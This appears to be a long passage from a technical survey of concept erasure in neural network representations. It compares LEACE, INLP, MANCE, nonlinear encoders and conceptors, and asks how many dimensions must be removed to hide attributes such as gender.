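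The example also shows why it is a mistake to remove the direction of a probe's weights, as INLP does. A linear regression that predicts the concept here has weights proportional to (1, −0.5), because subtracting some of x₂ cancels part of x₁ that is irrelevant to the concept. But the cross-covariance points along (1, 0), and projecting out (1, −0.5) turns that vector into (0.2, 0.4), so a new probe can still predict the concept. This is probably why removing an ordinary probe's direction left gender almost fully readable in the experiment by Naowarat and colleagues.

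The usefulness of LEACE's smaller change depends on how the representations are used next. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that projections which remove the same subspace lead to identical predictions if a linear model is retrained on the edited representations without regularisation, a penalty on large weights. In the example, both edits keep x₂ and discard the rest of x₁, so a retrained model has the same information either way.

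However, the choice can matter a lot if the later layers stay fixed. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with spectral removal. Predicting words from their frequencies alone would have given a loss of 2.90. Removing an equal number of random dimensions left the loss at 0.69. A researcher using only spectral removal would therefore have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

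LEACE's oblique projection can lengthen vectors, and in this setting the vectors in some models grew until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending in some of the orthogonal projection when needed. The blended projection still prevents linear classifiers from recovering the concept.

Holstege and colleagues use the same freedom in their method, SPLICE, which removes the same subspace as LEACE but leaves the covariance between the representations and a chosen task label, such as profession, unchanged. This is possible as long as the concept and the task don't share a direction. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives the conditions behind LEACE and SPLICE as special cases of a more general account of concepts in neural networks.

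### What the extra rounds remove

INLP's extra rounds sometimes appear to help. Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared word embeddings with human judgements of how similar words are. The correlation was 0.373 for the original embeddings, 0.385 after one mean projection, and 0.489 after 35 rounds of INLP. Perhaps the later rounds removed subtler traces of gender that mean projection missed.

But most of the improvement came between rounds 8 and 14, by which point a linear classifier could barely detect gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore tried one mean projection followed by 34 projections along random directions. Over 500 runs, the correlation averaged 0.478, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.50 that included INLP's result. Random projections alone, which did not target gender, gave 0.447, so most of the gain evidently came from having fewer dimensions.

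A test of gender stereotypes gave a similar result. Random projections alone usually made the scores slightly worse, so the targeted projection was necessary. After it, random projections worked about as well as further rounds of INLP. The extra rounds also had side effects, as INLP changed 43 of the 120 nearest neighbours for a random set of words, compared with 8 for mean projection. These experiments cover only one concept in one set of word embeddings, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the later rounds were still removing gender information.

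Removing surplus dimensions can also change the conclusions of research that uses erasure as a causal test. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 word classes. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768, and a classifier could still beat the majority guess. The edit had the largest effect on BERT's word predictions at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with INLP.

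### What the guarantee covers

The K − 1 result applies only to linear probes, and only to the data used to fit the edit, because the class means in new data will usually differ slightly.

Even a linear classifier can beat guessing in accuracy when the means are equal. Suppose that along some direction all women score 0, while 90% of men score 1 and 10% score −9. Both means are 0, so a probe trained by logistic regression learns nothing. But a classifier that predicts "man" for any score above 0.5 is right 95% of the time if the groups are equally large. Real representations are unlikely to be this skewed, though Haghighatkhah and colleagues acknowledge that outliers can distort mean projection. They also propose a version that uses a kind of multidimensional median, but they did not test it because the median requires too much computation in hundreds of dimensions.

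The minimum also assumes that the edit has access only to the representation. Belrose and colleagues show that an even smaller edit is enough if the label of each input is known. This edit shifts each input's representation by the difference between the overall mean and its class mean. All the class means then coincide, and the representations need not lose any dimensions. A firm that wants to hide an applicant's gender without first recording it can't use this method.

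A stricter standard may require more dimensions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* examines hospital X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient has a chest tube. About 88% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE gives the tube and no-tube images the same overall mean, but their means can still differ among patients with the same diagnosis.

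The study therefore introduces a variant that equalises the means within each diagnosis. Each of the two diagnoses has one difference in means to remove, so the edit takes out at most two dimensions. The variant recovered most of the accuracy on collapsed lungs that LEACE had lost, while leakage within each diagnosis stayed close to LEACE's. However, it loses the overall guarantee, because when the attribute and the task are associated, no edit can equalise the means both overall and within each diagnosis without destroying all linear information about the task.

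By the same count, hiding gender within each of 28 professions takes up to 28 dimensions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues similarly computed a separate gender direction for every profession in the biographies. The labels still determine the number of dimensions, but only after someone has decided which groups the guarantee should cover.

### Searching documents across languages and sources

Documents often have similar embeddings because they share a language or source, which makes it harder to find documents on the same subject. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used LEACE to remove information about language and source from the outputs of ten embedding models.

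One test used summaries of Swiss court cases in German and Italian. With two languages, LEACE needs to remove only one dimension. For one large multilingual model, the share of searches whose top result was the same case in the other language rose from 17.5% to 82.6% after that dimension was removed. In another test, Fan and colleagues grouped American newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders by topic. Three sources require removing at most two dimensions, and doing so improved the groupings for all ten models.

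Applying erasers fitted on political or legal texts did not reduce performance on unrelated search and similarity benchmarks. Removing principal components, which are chosen without labels, improved results less consistently and considerably reduced performance on those benchmarks. LEACE helped most when the first principal component accounted for a large share of the variance, probably because the unwanted attribute then dominated the distances between documents.

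LEACE doesn't always help. Fan and colleagues note that it had mixed results in earlier work on multilingual search, and in their own data, removing the source of English news articles brought no improvement. There were dozens of sources, so the K − 1 rule allowed dozens of dimensions to be removed, and many sources had only a handful of articles from which to estimate a class mean. Fan and colleagues suggest merging similar sources into broader categories, such as local and national newspapers, which would also reduce the number of dimensions to remove.

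## The case for removing dimensions until the concept cannot be recovered

The K − 1 rule stops linear probes, but someone trying to infer an applicant's gender can use any probe. On a second view, an edit should therefore keep removing dimensions until even a strong new probe does no better than guessing. The number of labels doesn't determine how many dimensions this takes, so the only way to find out is to remove some, train a new probe and test it.

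The view resembles the psychometric advice to extract too many factors rather than too few, since both rest on the belief that missing a dimension is worse than including an extra one. This is only an analogy, because the simulations behind the psychometric advice measured the effects of keeping extra factors, not of deleting extra dimensions.

### Iterative nullspace projection

INLP, the method from *Null It Out*, puts this view into practice. Other researchers had trained networks to hide an attribute from a classifier, but found that another classifier of the same design could often still detect it. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore designed INLP to keep training new classifiers. After each round, it projects the representations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of points its weights score as zero. It stops when a new classifier does no better than guessing the majority class.

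With two labels, each classifier has one weight vector, so each round removes one dimension. The projected data have no component along the earlier weight vectors, so each new one is orthogonal to them, and n rounds remove n dimensions.

Ravfogel and colleagues removed many dimensions in the original experiments. They ran 35 rounds on word embeddings, using three classes of words, so each round could remove more than one dimension. For the biographies, they used 100 classifiers on simple word counts, 150 on summed word vectors, and 300 on BERT's representations, which have only 768 dimensions. The BERT edit roughly halved the typical gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession, from 0.184 to 0.095, but profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

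In the biographies experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues aimed to hide gender within each profession as well as overall, so in each round they trained the classifier on a single randomly chosen profession. But equalising the means for men and women within all 28 professions takes at most 28 dimensions, so this stricter aim doesn't explain why they removed 300.

Researchers concluded at the time that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, and they had some evidence for this. After ten hand-picked directions, such as "she" minus "he", were removed from the word embeddings, a linear classifier still reached 80.7% accuracy, while ten rounds of INLP reduced it to 54.4%. But RLACE later achieved the same protection against linear probes by removing one dimension.

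### Why INLP needs so many rounds

A classifier's weights need not point along the difference between the class means. Correlated coordinates caused this mismatch in the LEACE example, but unequal variances can cause it too. Suppose each representation has two independent coordinates. On the first, women average 3 and men −3, each with a standard deviation of 3, so the groups overlap considerably. On the second, women average 1 and men −1, each with a standard deviation of only 0.25, so the groups barely overlap.

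The best linear classifier weights each coordinate by the difference in means divided by the variance. The weights are 6/9 ≈ 0.67 for the first coordinate and 2/0.0625 = 32 for the second. The classifier is almost always right, and it relies almost entirely on the second coordinate.

If INLP removes this direction, the first coordinate survives nearly intact, and a new classifier can use it to predict gender with 84% accuracy. A second round removes that too, leaving nothing. Removing only the direction (3, 1), in which the means differ, would have been enough. The remaining coordinate would be proportional to 3x₂ − x₁, which averages 3 − 3 = 0 for women and −3 + 3 = 0 for men. Any other information in that combination would survive.

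If we divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, the two directions would coincide and one round of INLP would be enough. More data would not help, because the example involves no sampling error.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* proves the general point for linear regression. If the rows of X are centred representations and y contains the labels, INLP first removes the direction (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, whereas removing Xᵀy would be enough. The extra factor (XᵀX)⁻¹ tilts the weights towards coordinates with little variance. The paper also shows that INLP would be optimal if each round found the direction that covaries most with the labels, but classifiers aren't trained to find it.

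The large numbers of dimensions removed in the original experiments therefore mostly reflect how INLP chooses directions. They are poor evidence that gender needs hundreds of dimensions, or that a linear edit should remove more than K − 1.

### What equal means leave behind

Nonlinear probes are a much better reason to remove more dimensions. Suppose one coordinate encodes both gender and profession, with male doctors at 3, female doctors at 1, female lawyers at −1 and male lawyers at −3. If the four groups are equally large, men and women both average zero, so logistic regression learns nothing about gender. But a probe that uses the distance from zero can identify everyone's gender.

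The means are equal here, but the variance is 9 for men and 1 for women. Even with equal variances, the distributions could have different shapes, for example if one group formed a single cluster and the other formed two. LEACE does not address either kind of difference.

Such differences occur in real representations. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) tested linear erasure against kernel classifiers, which in effect apply a linear classifier to a longer list of features, such as the squares and products of the original coordinates. After linear erasure, a kernel classifier could still identify gender from word embeddings and from BERT's representations with over 99% accuracy.

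They then removed one dimension from the longer list of features and trained a small network to make the corresponding change to the original representations. Probes that used the same kernel could no longer recover gender, but probes with other kernels still could.

Signs of this problem had already appeared in tests on word embeddings. After INLP, a small neural network still recovered gender, but a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, also nonlinear, did no better than chance. If Ravfogel and colleagues had tried only the support vector machine, they might have concluded that gender was gone.

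### Matching more than the means

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) combines several kinds of edit. The full version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE, which removes one dimension for a concept with two labels. It then removes the two directions in which the covariance matrices of the two classes, Σ₊ and Σ₋, differ most. These are the leading eigenvectors of Σ₊ − Σ₋. In the example with doctors and lawyers, the difference along the line is 9 − 1 = 8.

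After these projections, the method repeats a nonlinear edit for up to 60 rounds. It trains a small neural network to predict the concept, with a new network every eight rounds, and calculates how changing each representation would affect the prediction. It uses this calculation to move each representation a short distance, but only along directions in which nearby unedited representations vary. Avitan and colleagues expect representations to lie near a curved surface, or manifold, and reason that edits that stay close to it should do less damage to other information.

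They tested the method in 119 settings. Thirty-nine of these combined 13 language models with three concepts: gender, the safety of a response, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The other 80 used images of faces. They compared the method with older ones and with Obliviator, a nonlinear method designed to remove dependence on the concept gradually (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026, *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*).

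The table shows the language models' results when accuracy on a second concept could fall by at most three percentage points. Leakage is the accuracy of a new nonlinear probe minus the accuracy of always guessing the majority class.

| Method | Dimensions removed | Leakage (points) | Settings at chance, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 1 | 18.6 | 5 |
| LEACE and covariance projection | 3 | 8.9 | 16 |
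| INLP | 1 per round | 13.8 | 7 |
| Obliviator | Not a projection | 4.0 | 13 |
| MANCE++ | 3, then nonlinear edits | 0.0 | 32 |

Removing two dimensions beyond the K − 1 rule cut average leakage by about half, which is good evidence that differences in covariance matter. The benefit varied by concept. Linear erasure was already enough for sycophancy, but for gender a nonlinear probe still beat guessing by 14.8 points after all three dimensions were removed. The nonlinear edits reduced that margin to 1.0 point.

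The average of zero for MANCE++ makes the method look slightly better than it is, partly because it leaves out two settings in which every version of the edit did too much damage. For each iterative method, Avitan and colleagues reported the round with the lowest leakage within the damage limit, and they seem to have chosen that round on the same test data used to score it. With many rounds to choose from, some will score well by luck, but luck could hardly explain a drop from 18.6 points to zero.

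The probe is a bigger concern, because a stronger one might find more leakage. The probe that measured leakage had 128 units per layer and trained for at most 200 steps, while the networks that guided the edits had 512 hidden units and trained for 800. Avitan and colleagues say that their figures are measurements with one type of probe, not guarantees.

In the image experiments, preserving a second concept was harder when it was closely related to the one being erased. For example, being male correlates strongly with not wearing lipstick. When Avitan and colleagues tried to preserve the five attributes most correlated with the target, MANCE++ stayed within a one-point loss for only 19 of the 40 attributes, and within a three-point loss for 34.

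### Keeping everything except the concept

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) instead train an encoder, a small neural network that turns each representation into a code of 512 numbers. They train it together with a decoder that tries to reconstruct the original representation from the code and the correct concept label, such as a person's gender. Because the decoder receives the label, the code doesn't need to contain the concept, but it must contain everything else the decoder needs.

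The training objective adds a penalty for any statistical dependence between the code and the label:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × dependence

A larger λ puts more emphasis on erasure. Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the label, then no probe of any kind can recover the concept, and all other information survives. The proof assumes that this other information is independent of the concept, which is not true of gender and profession, because some professions have far more women than others. The proof also doesn't guarantee that training will achieve either perfect reconstruction or independence.

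With the method applied to BERT's representations of biographies, a strong nonlinear probe predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for guessing. Accuracy on profession fell from about 80.5% to about 74%. At a similar level of gender leakage, Obliviator reduced profession accuracy to about 56%, or 61% when it used profession labels during erasure.

The results were less complete for some newer models. With Llama-3.2-1B, gender accuracy was still around 63%, although profession accuracy was about 81%.

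### Reshaping instead of removing

These nonlinear results don't show that an edit should remove more dimensions. In the example with doctors and lawyers, an edit could move both groups of doctors to 2 and both groups of lawyers to −2. No probe could then recover gender, but profession would still be perfectly readable. The points would still lie along a line, so the edit would have removed no dimensions. Projecting the line away would also hide gender, but it would destroy profession too.

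The experiments with MANCE suggest that real representations are somewhat like this. Avitan and colleagues report that removing more than two covariance directions didn't reduce leakage further and began to damage other information. The remaining leakage fell only when they moved individual representations by different amounts in different directions.

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, had made a similar change to INLP. They replaced its linear classifier with a neural network and moved each representation according to the network's gradient at that point. Because the direction differs between representations, the method can run for many rounds without reducing the number of dimensions the data occupy.

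Simai and colleagues shortened BERT's representations from 768 numbers to 512, but calling this the removal of 256 dimensions would be misleading because their nonlinear encoder can rearrange information before compressing it. They also controlled leakage by changing λ while keeping the code the same length. For these methods, the removed rank is therefore a poor measure of how much protection the edit gives. LEOPARD, the method from Saillenfest and Lemberger's *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, is closer to the original idea because it uses a projection to make whole distributions match.

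Some reshaping edits are reversible, so anyone who knows how they work can undo them. Simai and colleagues tested this on representations of toxic and non-toxic text, using an older method that matches the means and covariances of the two groups. Probes detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy after the edit, but 84.9% after the researchers reversed it, close to the 86.8% for untouched representations. Their own method has no exact inverse because it passes the representations through the shorter code. A projection can't be reversed either, so a cautious user might still prefer to remove dimensions if the edit will be public.

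### Why one failed probe is not enough

The rule "continue until the probe fails" works only if a failed probe means that the concept is gone. But Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can have exactly the same accuracy on a representation that still contains the concept as on one that no longer does.

Correlated labels make this problem worse. In one experiment, the main task was to decide whether the second sentence in a pair contradicted the first, and the concept to erase was the presence of negation words such as "never". If the two labels agree 80% of the time, a probe can predict negation with 80% accuracy from a representation that contains only the answer to the main task. So if a probe scores 80% after an edit, we can't tell whether negation was removed completely or only partly.

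Kumar and colleagues got this ambiguous result from adversarial training, which trains a network to do the main task while making a probe fail. The probe's accuracy fell to about the rate at which the labels agreed, then stopped falling. To find out whether the network still used negation, they looked at examples where the usual link between negation and contradiction did not hold. The network still used negation, though less than before.

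Removing dimensions until the probe reaches chance accuracy can be even worse, because a probe for the concept may also rely on features that belong to the main task. Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Each round of INLP may then remove some main-task information.

INLP was tested on classifiers trained not to use the concept at all, so a good erasure method should have left their accuracy unchanged. On an artificial task, accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%) at every tested level of correlation between the concept and the task, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

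Stopping early did not solve the problem. When the labels agreed 80% of the time, accuracy on the main task began to fall at about the seventh round. By then, changing the concept in the input shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP started. The projections had mixed the two kinds of features, so a classifier that had ignored the concept now depended on it. This also makes INLP a weaker causal test, because a fall in accuracy after erasure doesn't prove that the network was using the concept.

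LEACE avoids one of these problems because it doesn't depend on a particular probe's weights, but it still can't separate a concept from a task that correlates with it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* explains what this means for people who check an edit by training a probe.

A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE will score exactly 0.5, or chance, whatever the representations contain. LEACE guarantees this score, so it provides no evidence about new data. Testing the probe on new data is more informative, but can still miss leakage that appears only within groups.

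In the hospital X-rays, chest tubes and collapsed lungs are so strongly associated that the diagnosis alone predicts tubes with a score of about 0.89. After LEACE, the embeddings still held information about tubes that the diagnosis did not provide. A probe could detect who had a tube among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a probe that used only the embeddings scored lower than the diagnosis alone.

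A more convincing test uses several kinds of probe. Simai and colleagues tried three more on their edited biographies, and none predicted gender with more than 56.8% accuracy. They also erased information about whether tweets were in African-American or Standard American English. The choice of probe mattered more on this dataset, where guessing gives 50.1%. A neural network reached 52.9%, while a much simpler method that compares each tweet with its nearest neighbours reached 57.3%.

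Finally, whether a test detects remaining information depends on the amount of data. Simai and colleagues tested statistically for any remaining dependence between their codes and the dialect of the tweets. The test detected none in 20 samples of 1,000 tweets, but it detected some in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000 tweets. Someone who ran only the smaller test would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

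## The case that a concept has no single number of dimensions

A third view is that there is no single right number of dimensions to remove for a concept, contrary to what the K − 1 rule and the advice to remove dimensions until probes fail both imply. Jin and colleagues show that an iterative method can remove one dimension or several for the same concept, depending only on the coordinates that describe the representations. If so, the number can't be a property of the concept alone.

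### Counting directions by erasing them

Some researchers use iterative erasure to measure how a network represents a concept. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) in effect applied INLP to networks that process video, removing directions until new linear probes could no longer predict, for example, which way a ball was moving. They had to remove about 20 directions for whether a video showed a physically possible event, and 40 to 50 for the direction of motion, rising to 80 near the network's output. They concluded that the networks spread this information over many dimensions.

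Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, ran a similar count on the same set of possible and impossible videos and found only two or three directions. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Alam used a different network and trained the probe on only 216 videos. The probe's accuracy also peaked at 70.1%, compared with roughly 85 to 95% for the main networks in the earlier study, and a probe that starts closer to chance may fall to chance in fewer rounds.

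Jin and colleagues' argument goes further, because it applies even if the network, the videos and the type of probe all stay the same.

### How one concept can take one removal or two

The main example has two independent variables, a signal *S* and noise *N*, each with mean zero and variance one. The label is the sign of *S*, and the representation is (*S* + *aN*, *N*), where *a* controls how much noise gets into the first coordinate. Changing *a* never destroys information, since subtracting *a* times the second coordinate from the first recovers *S*.

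When a = 0, the representation is (S, N). A linear regression puts all its weight on the first coordinate, and removing that direction leaves only noise, so one round is enough.

When a = 1, the representation is (S + N, N). The regression's weights are now proportional to (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the noise. Removing this direction leaves the component along (1, 1), which is proportional to S + 2N. This component still explains (2/π)/5, or 12.7%, of the variance in the label, compared with 2/π, or 63.7%, before the edit. A new probe could guess the label correctly about 65% of the time. The method therefore runs a second round, which removes the only dimension left.

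Deleting the first coordinate is enough to erase the concept for any value of a, because the second coordinate contains only noise. The guarding rank is therefore one, even against nonlinear probes. Jin and colleagues prove that the iterative method still needs two rounds whenever a is not zero. A ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, does not change this at any strength.

They distinguish several quantities that people might call the concept's dimension:

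| Quantity | Meaning | a = 0 | Any other a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient dimension | Fewest linear combinations of the coordinates that contain everything the representation reveals about the label | 1 | 1 |
| Guarding rank | Smallest removed rank that hides the label | 1 | 1 |
| Iteration count | Rounds before the method stops | 1 | 2 |
| Cumulative edit rank | Removed rank after all the rounds | 1 | 2 |

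In the video study, the number of rounds and the cumulative edit rank differ because the probes predicted the sine and cosine of the direction of motion, so each round removed two directions. Jin and colleagues prove a matching result for two signals and two noise variables. The sufficient dimension and guarding rank are always two, but mixing in noise increases the number of rounds from one to two and the cumulative edit rank from two to four, which is the whole space.

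The jump in the count can make a small effect look large. Without a ridge penalty, the share of the label's variance that survives the first round is

(2/π)a² / (a² + (a² + 1)²)

The leftover peaks at 12.7% when a = 1 and is only 0.6% when a = 0.1. With real data, most researchers would miss a leftover that small and stop after one round.

### How large the difference can get

In a larger test, Jin and colleagues generated eight independent variables and a numerical target that depended on only two of them. They mixed the variables with random invertible matrices, then removed one direction at a time. When the matrix only rotated the space, the method stopped after removing two directions. When the matrix stretched some directions at least three times as much as others, the method removed all eight dimensions, including six dimensions of unrelated information that it should have preserved.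 This happened in all 50 trials at each of four levels of stretching.

This test was unusually strict because the method stopped only when the covariance with the target was exactly zero. Jin and colleagues therefore also tried the stopping rule from the video study. The label was now a random angle, and the representation combined its sine and cosine with two noise variables. The method stopped when a probe explained less than 10% of the variance in held-out data or missed the angle by more than 80 degrees on average. The table shows the results of 20 runs per condition, with a limit of eight rounds.

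| Examples | Runs with a second round, a = 0 | Mean rounds, a = 0 | Runs with a second round, a = 1 | Mean rounds, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45% | 1.80 | 40% | 1.85 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1.00 | 75% | 2.95 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 1.00 | 100% | 5.75 |

With 4,000 examples, the count clearly depended on a. With mild mixing (a = 0.25), every run still stopped after one round, but at every tested value from 0.5 to 2, every run needed at least two. With 500 examples, the count was unreliable even at a = 0, so it also depends on the amount of data.

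The average of 5.75 rounds is odd, because each round was meant to remove two dimensions from a space that had only four. The likely explanation is that these probes started from random weights and kept some weight on directions already removed, so later rounds partly repeated earlier ones. Multiplying the number of rounds by two would give 11.5 dimensions, more than the space contains.

Jin and colleagues also tested a real network, V-JEPA 2, from the video study. They used its representations of photographs to predict whether a hand was touching an object, and changed the coordinates by stretching some directions more than others. After ten removals in the original coordinates, a linear probe scored 0.599, where 0.5 is chance. When the largest stretch was ten times the smallest, the score after ten removals was 0.791, even though they had standardized every coordinate before erasing.

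They then repeated the comparison, using separate photographs to find the directions, train the new probes and test them. After ten removals, the scores were 0.665 in the original coordinates and 0.776 in the stretched ones, and the stretched coordinates left more leakage in all 25 comparisons. Twenty random rotations reproduced the original results almost exactly, so the problem comes from stretching and shearing the space. The researchers chose the stretches themselves, so the test shows that the count can change but doesn't measure how much it varies among networks people actually train.

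### Measuring angles in a way that keeps the count stable

Coordinates matter because an orthogonal projection needs a definition of a right angle. A metric, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, provides that definition. The usual metric is the dot product, and shearing the coordinates changes which directions are perpendicular under it.

Let w be a probe's weights and G the matrix that defines the metric. Removing the probe's direction then means

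x′ = x − Gw(wᵀx) / (wᵀGw)

If G is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary orthogonal projection. If G is the covariance matrix of the representations, the edit subtracts from each coordinate the part that the probe's score linearly predicts. In the example with a = 1, the weights are w = (1, −1) and the score is wᵀx = S. The product Gw is (1, 0) and wᵀGw is 1, so the edit turns (S + N, N) into (N, N). One round removes the signal, and LEACE would make the same edit.

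Jin and colleagues prove that this kind of stability holds generally. If the new coordinates are z = Ax, the metric must change from G to AGAᵀ to preserve the lengths and angles of all weight vectors. If the probe's training and penalty change to match, every round removes the same information in both coordinate systems, so the count stays the same. A covariance matrix automatically changes this way. In the V-JEPA 2 test, erasure with the covariance metric gave the same results in all the stretched coordinates. It also erased the concept faster, scoring 0.587 after one removal, slightly below the ordinary method's score after ten.

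The theorem requires a metric that is computed from the original representations and stays fixed during erasure. When there are few examples, statisticians often stabilise a covariance estimate by blending it with the identity matrix, but this generally breaks the theorem's guarantee.

The theorem also doesn't identify a correct metric. If we start with the dot product in the coordinates where a = 1 and transport it properly to all other coordinates, the count is two everywhere. If we start instead with the dot product in the coordinates where a = 0, the count is one everywhere.

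Guarding rank avoids this problem for linear probes. An invertible change of coordinates doesn't change the rank of the cross-covariance, so the K − 1 rule holds in any coordinates.

### Do the network's own coordinates settle the matter?

A defender of iterative counts could reply that nobody shears a real network's representations. The network's later layers use one particular set of coordinates, so perhaps the count in those coordinates is the one that matters.

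A network can compute the same function with different angles between its representations. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplied the representations in two trained image classifiers by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse. The two changes cancelled out, so the predictions stayed the same, but each image's lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had an average overlap of about 0.72, where 1 means identical lists.

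The reply is stronger for transformers, the design behind most language models, because they repeatedly normalise their representations. One common method, RMSNorm, rescales each representation according to its length. Rotations preserve length, so *SliceGPT* (2024) can rotate a transformer's representations without changing its output. Shears change length, so adjusting the next layer's weights would not undo them. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) finds that if the network keeps its separate scale for each coordinate, the only rotations and reflections that generally preserve its output are those that reorder coordinates or flip their signs.

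Rotations did not change the erasure results in Jin and colleagues' test, so these findings suggest that ordinary counts are less arbitrary for transformers than the two-variable example implies. This inference combines results from separate papers, none of which tested it directly.

Training also seems to give the original coordinates some significance. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched individual coordinates in one language model with the most similar ones in others. The matched coordinates had an average correlation of 0.27, which fell to 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small but appeared in all 12 comparisons. This result gives only limited support to iterative counts, because rotating the coordinates wouldn't change the count.

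Even if the original coordinates are special, later layers may not respond equally to every direction. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, measures a small change to a representation by how much it changes the model's next-word predictions. Across 99 tests on 11 models, the median ratio between the change predicted by the metric's formula and the actual change was 1.000. For measuring what later layers respond to, a metric like this seems more suitable than the dot product. But it varies from input to input, and some directions may not affect the output at all, so it would need averaging and adjustment before it could define the number of dimensions to erase.

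Jin and colleagues accept that researchers may study a network in its original coordinates if they state that choice. They also don't dispute the separate steering evidence from the video study. Changing a representation along a single probe direction left an error of more than 80 degrees in the decoded direction of motion, while changing it along all the probe directions reduced the error to less than half a degree. The high-dimensional edit clearly worked in that network, but we can't infer from the number of directions it used how many dimensions motion "really" has.

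### Why the best number of factors depends on the aim

Psychometricians have a different reason to doubt that one number is right. Real questionnaires have minor factors as well as major ones, so any cutoff between them depends partly on the purpose of the analysis. *Choosing the Optimal Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Preacher, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes the aim of approximating the process that produced the answers from the aim of predicting the answers of new people from the same population.

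Adding a factor usually brings the model closer to the truth, but it also makes each estimate less precise, because more loadings have to be estimated from the same data. Someone who wants to describe the underlying process cares mainly about getting closer to the truth, while someone who wants to predict new samples must balance that against the loss of precision.

Preacher and colleagues simulated questionnaires with 9 to 15 items, one to five major factors that explained 60% of the variance, and some minor factors. They fitted models to one sample and tested their predictions on another. With 100 respondents, the number of factors that predicted best was close to the number of major factors. With larger samples it increased, sometimes substantially, because there were enough data to estimate minor factors well. The best number for prediction therefore depended on the sample size, even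 within the same population.

The two aims also require different statistics. Preacher and colleagues recovered the major factors most reliably by using the lower confidence limit of RMSEA, a measure of a model's misfit relative to its complexity. They kept the smallest number of factors that brought this limit below 0.05. For predicting new samples, AIC worked best, which rewards good fit but penalises each extra parameter.

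They illustrated the difference with a 30-item questionnaire designed to measure how much students valued academic achievement, social love and independence. They fitted models to the answers of 212 students and tested them on the answers of another 213. They judged three factors to be the best approximation of the truth, which matched the questionnaire's design. The RMSEA limit was 0.051 with three factors and 0.044 with four, so a strict cutoff would give four. AIC was best with eight factors, and seven predicted the second group's answers best. Nine factors predicted them worse than three did.

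When the two aims lead to different answers, Preacher and colleagues recommend the number that predicts better, as long as the model fits acceptably and the factors make sense.

People also erase concepts for different purposes. Someone describing how a network represents gender might reasonably ignore a weak direction, but someone protecting job applicants might not, because a probe could use it. The similarity between psychometrics and erasure is an inference from the two literatures, and their reasons for doubting a single number differ. Psychometricians face many real but minor factors, whereas in Jin and colleagues' example the concept has only one dimension and the second removal is due entirely to the method.

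### Shrinking directions instead of choosing a cutoff

If some directions belong to a concept more than others, an edit could shrink each by a different amount instead of deleting some and keeping the rest. A matrix called a conceptor does this. Herbert Jaeger introduced conceptors to control recurrent neural networks, and Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, apply them to language models. The formula is

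C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

where R is the average of xxᵀ over representations x that express the concept. The eigenvalues of R measure how strong these representations are in different directions. The number α is the aperture, which controls how much of the space the conceptor includes. C keeps a share σ/(σ + α⁻²) of a direction with eigenvalue σ. To erase the concept, we apply I − C, which removes that share and keeps the rest.

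Suppose R has two eigenvalues, 4 and 0.25. A hard cutoff must either delete the weaker direction completely or leave it untouched. With α = 1, the conceptor removes 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of the stronger direction and 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 20% of the weaker one. Other apertures give very different edits:

| Aperture α | Removed from the stronger direction | Removed from the weaker direction | Total, in dimensions |
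|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 94% | 50% | 1.44 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 96% | 1.96 |

The total in the last column is the trace of C, a soft count of dimensions. It can take any value between zero and two, so the conceptor avoids a sharp cutoff. But someone still has to choose α, which largely determines the count.

A conceptor with a large aperture can capture far more than the intended concept. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues built conceptors for sentiment, political leaning and depression from 200 sentences each, so the trace could be at most 200. With α = 10, it averaged between about 189 and 198, depending on the concept and model. They used the conceptors to steer the models, but erasing with I − C at the same aperture would remove nearly all the information in the directions those sentences span, including much about their topics and wording.

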